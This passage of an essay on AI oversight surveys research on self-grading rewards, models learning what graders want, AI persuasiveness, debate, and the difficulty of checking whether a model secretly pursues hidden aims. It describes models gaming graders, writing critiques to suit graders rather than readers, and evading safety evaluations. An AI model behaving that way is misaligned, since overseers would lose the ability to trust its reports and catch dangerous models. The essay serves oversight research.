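*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained to grade its own proofs. The model writes a proof and then an assessment of it, and a separately trained verifier scores the proof. About a quarter of the model's reward depends on the assessment, including how closely its grade matches the verifier's. The model therefore earns more for a flawed proof when it acknowledges the flaws than when it presents the proof as complete. But matching the verifier's grade makes the assessment accurate only when the verifier is right, so the model could learn to miss the same errors as the verifier.

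None of this reveals mistakes that the model hasn't detected. A chatbot that never learned how ibuprofen affects lithium could honestly report no known problem with its answer. A confession is most useful to the woman with the sore knee when the model has guessed, skipped a search or ignored part of her question, because the model may have some record of doing so.

### Convincing the grader

Models can also learn what their graders want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. If the same happens to a model that writes critiques, it may write them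 to suit the grader, even if that makes them less useful to the reader.

Such a model may persuade people easily. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study didn't train models to write false critiques, but a system this persuasive could probably make a weak objection sound strong, so a reader who feels convinced by a critique has poor evidence that it is true.

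Supporters of debate can reply that persuasion is less effective when someone can check the claims. Wen's result disappeared in the corrected rerun, where the reward model was given the passage. Elasky's stronger judges worked through the problems themselves, and in Kenton's experiment an opposing critic kept the solver from fooling the judge, even though the critic was misleading too. But all of these tasks had definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones on subjective questions.

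### Judgements that don't break into checkable parts

Some questions have no short calculation or passage that settles them. The usual proposal is to break such a question into smaller ones that a person can judge, then combine the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this may fail for an important kind of question. Co-author Geoffrey Irving helped invent debate as an oversight method.

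Their example is research into whether a new AI model is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Developers can't release the model just to see whether it does harm, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on other models. If AI agents do this research, human reviewers can check whether the agents' code runs, but they must also judge how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts may disagree even about that smaller question.

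Combining the parts is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each find no sign of hidden aims, and each has a one in five chance of missing them if they exist. If the papers' errors were independent, the chance that all ten missed the problem would be about one in ten million. If all ten relied on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be close to one in five. This is the same problem as correlated votes, but here nobody has an answer key for measuring the correlation. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents may make the problem worse because they share training data and methods, and that existing forms of debate have no good way to handle it.

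They also expect training on human approval to leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Wen's experiment is a small, imperfect example. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe may release it before that happens.

Bowkis and colleagues rely on argument and ran no experiment to measure how often these failures occur. They accept that breaking up a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody yet knows how often this is true of the research they describe. One test they suggest is to give non-specialists different kinds of AI help on questions that only specialists can judge, then compare the two groups' conclusions.
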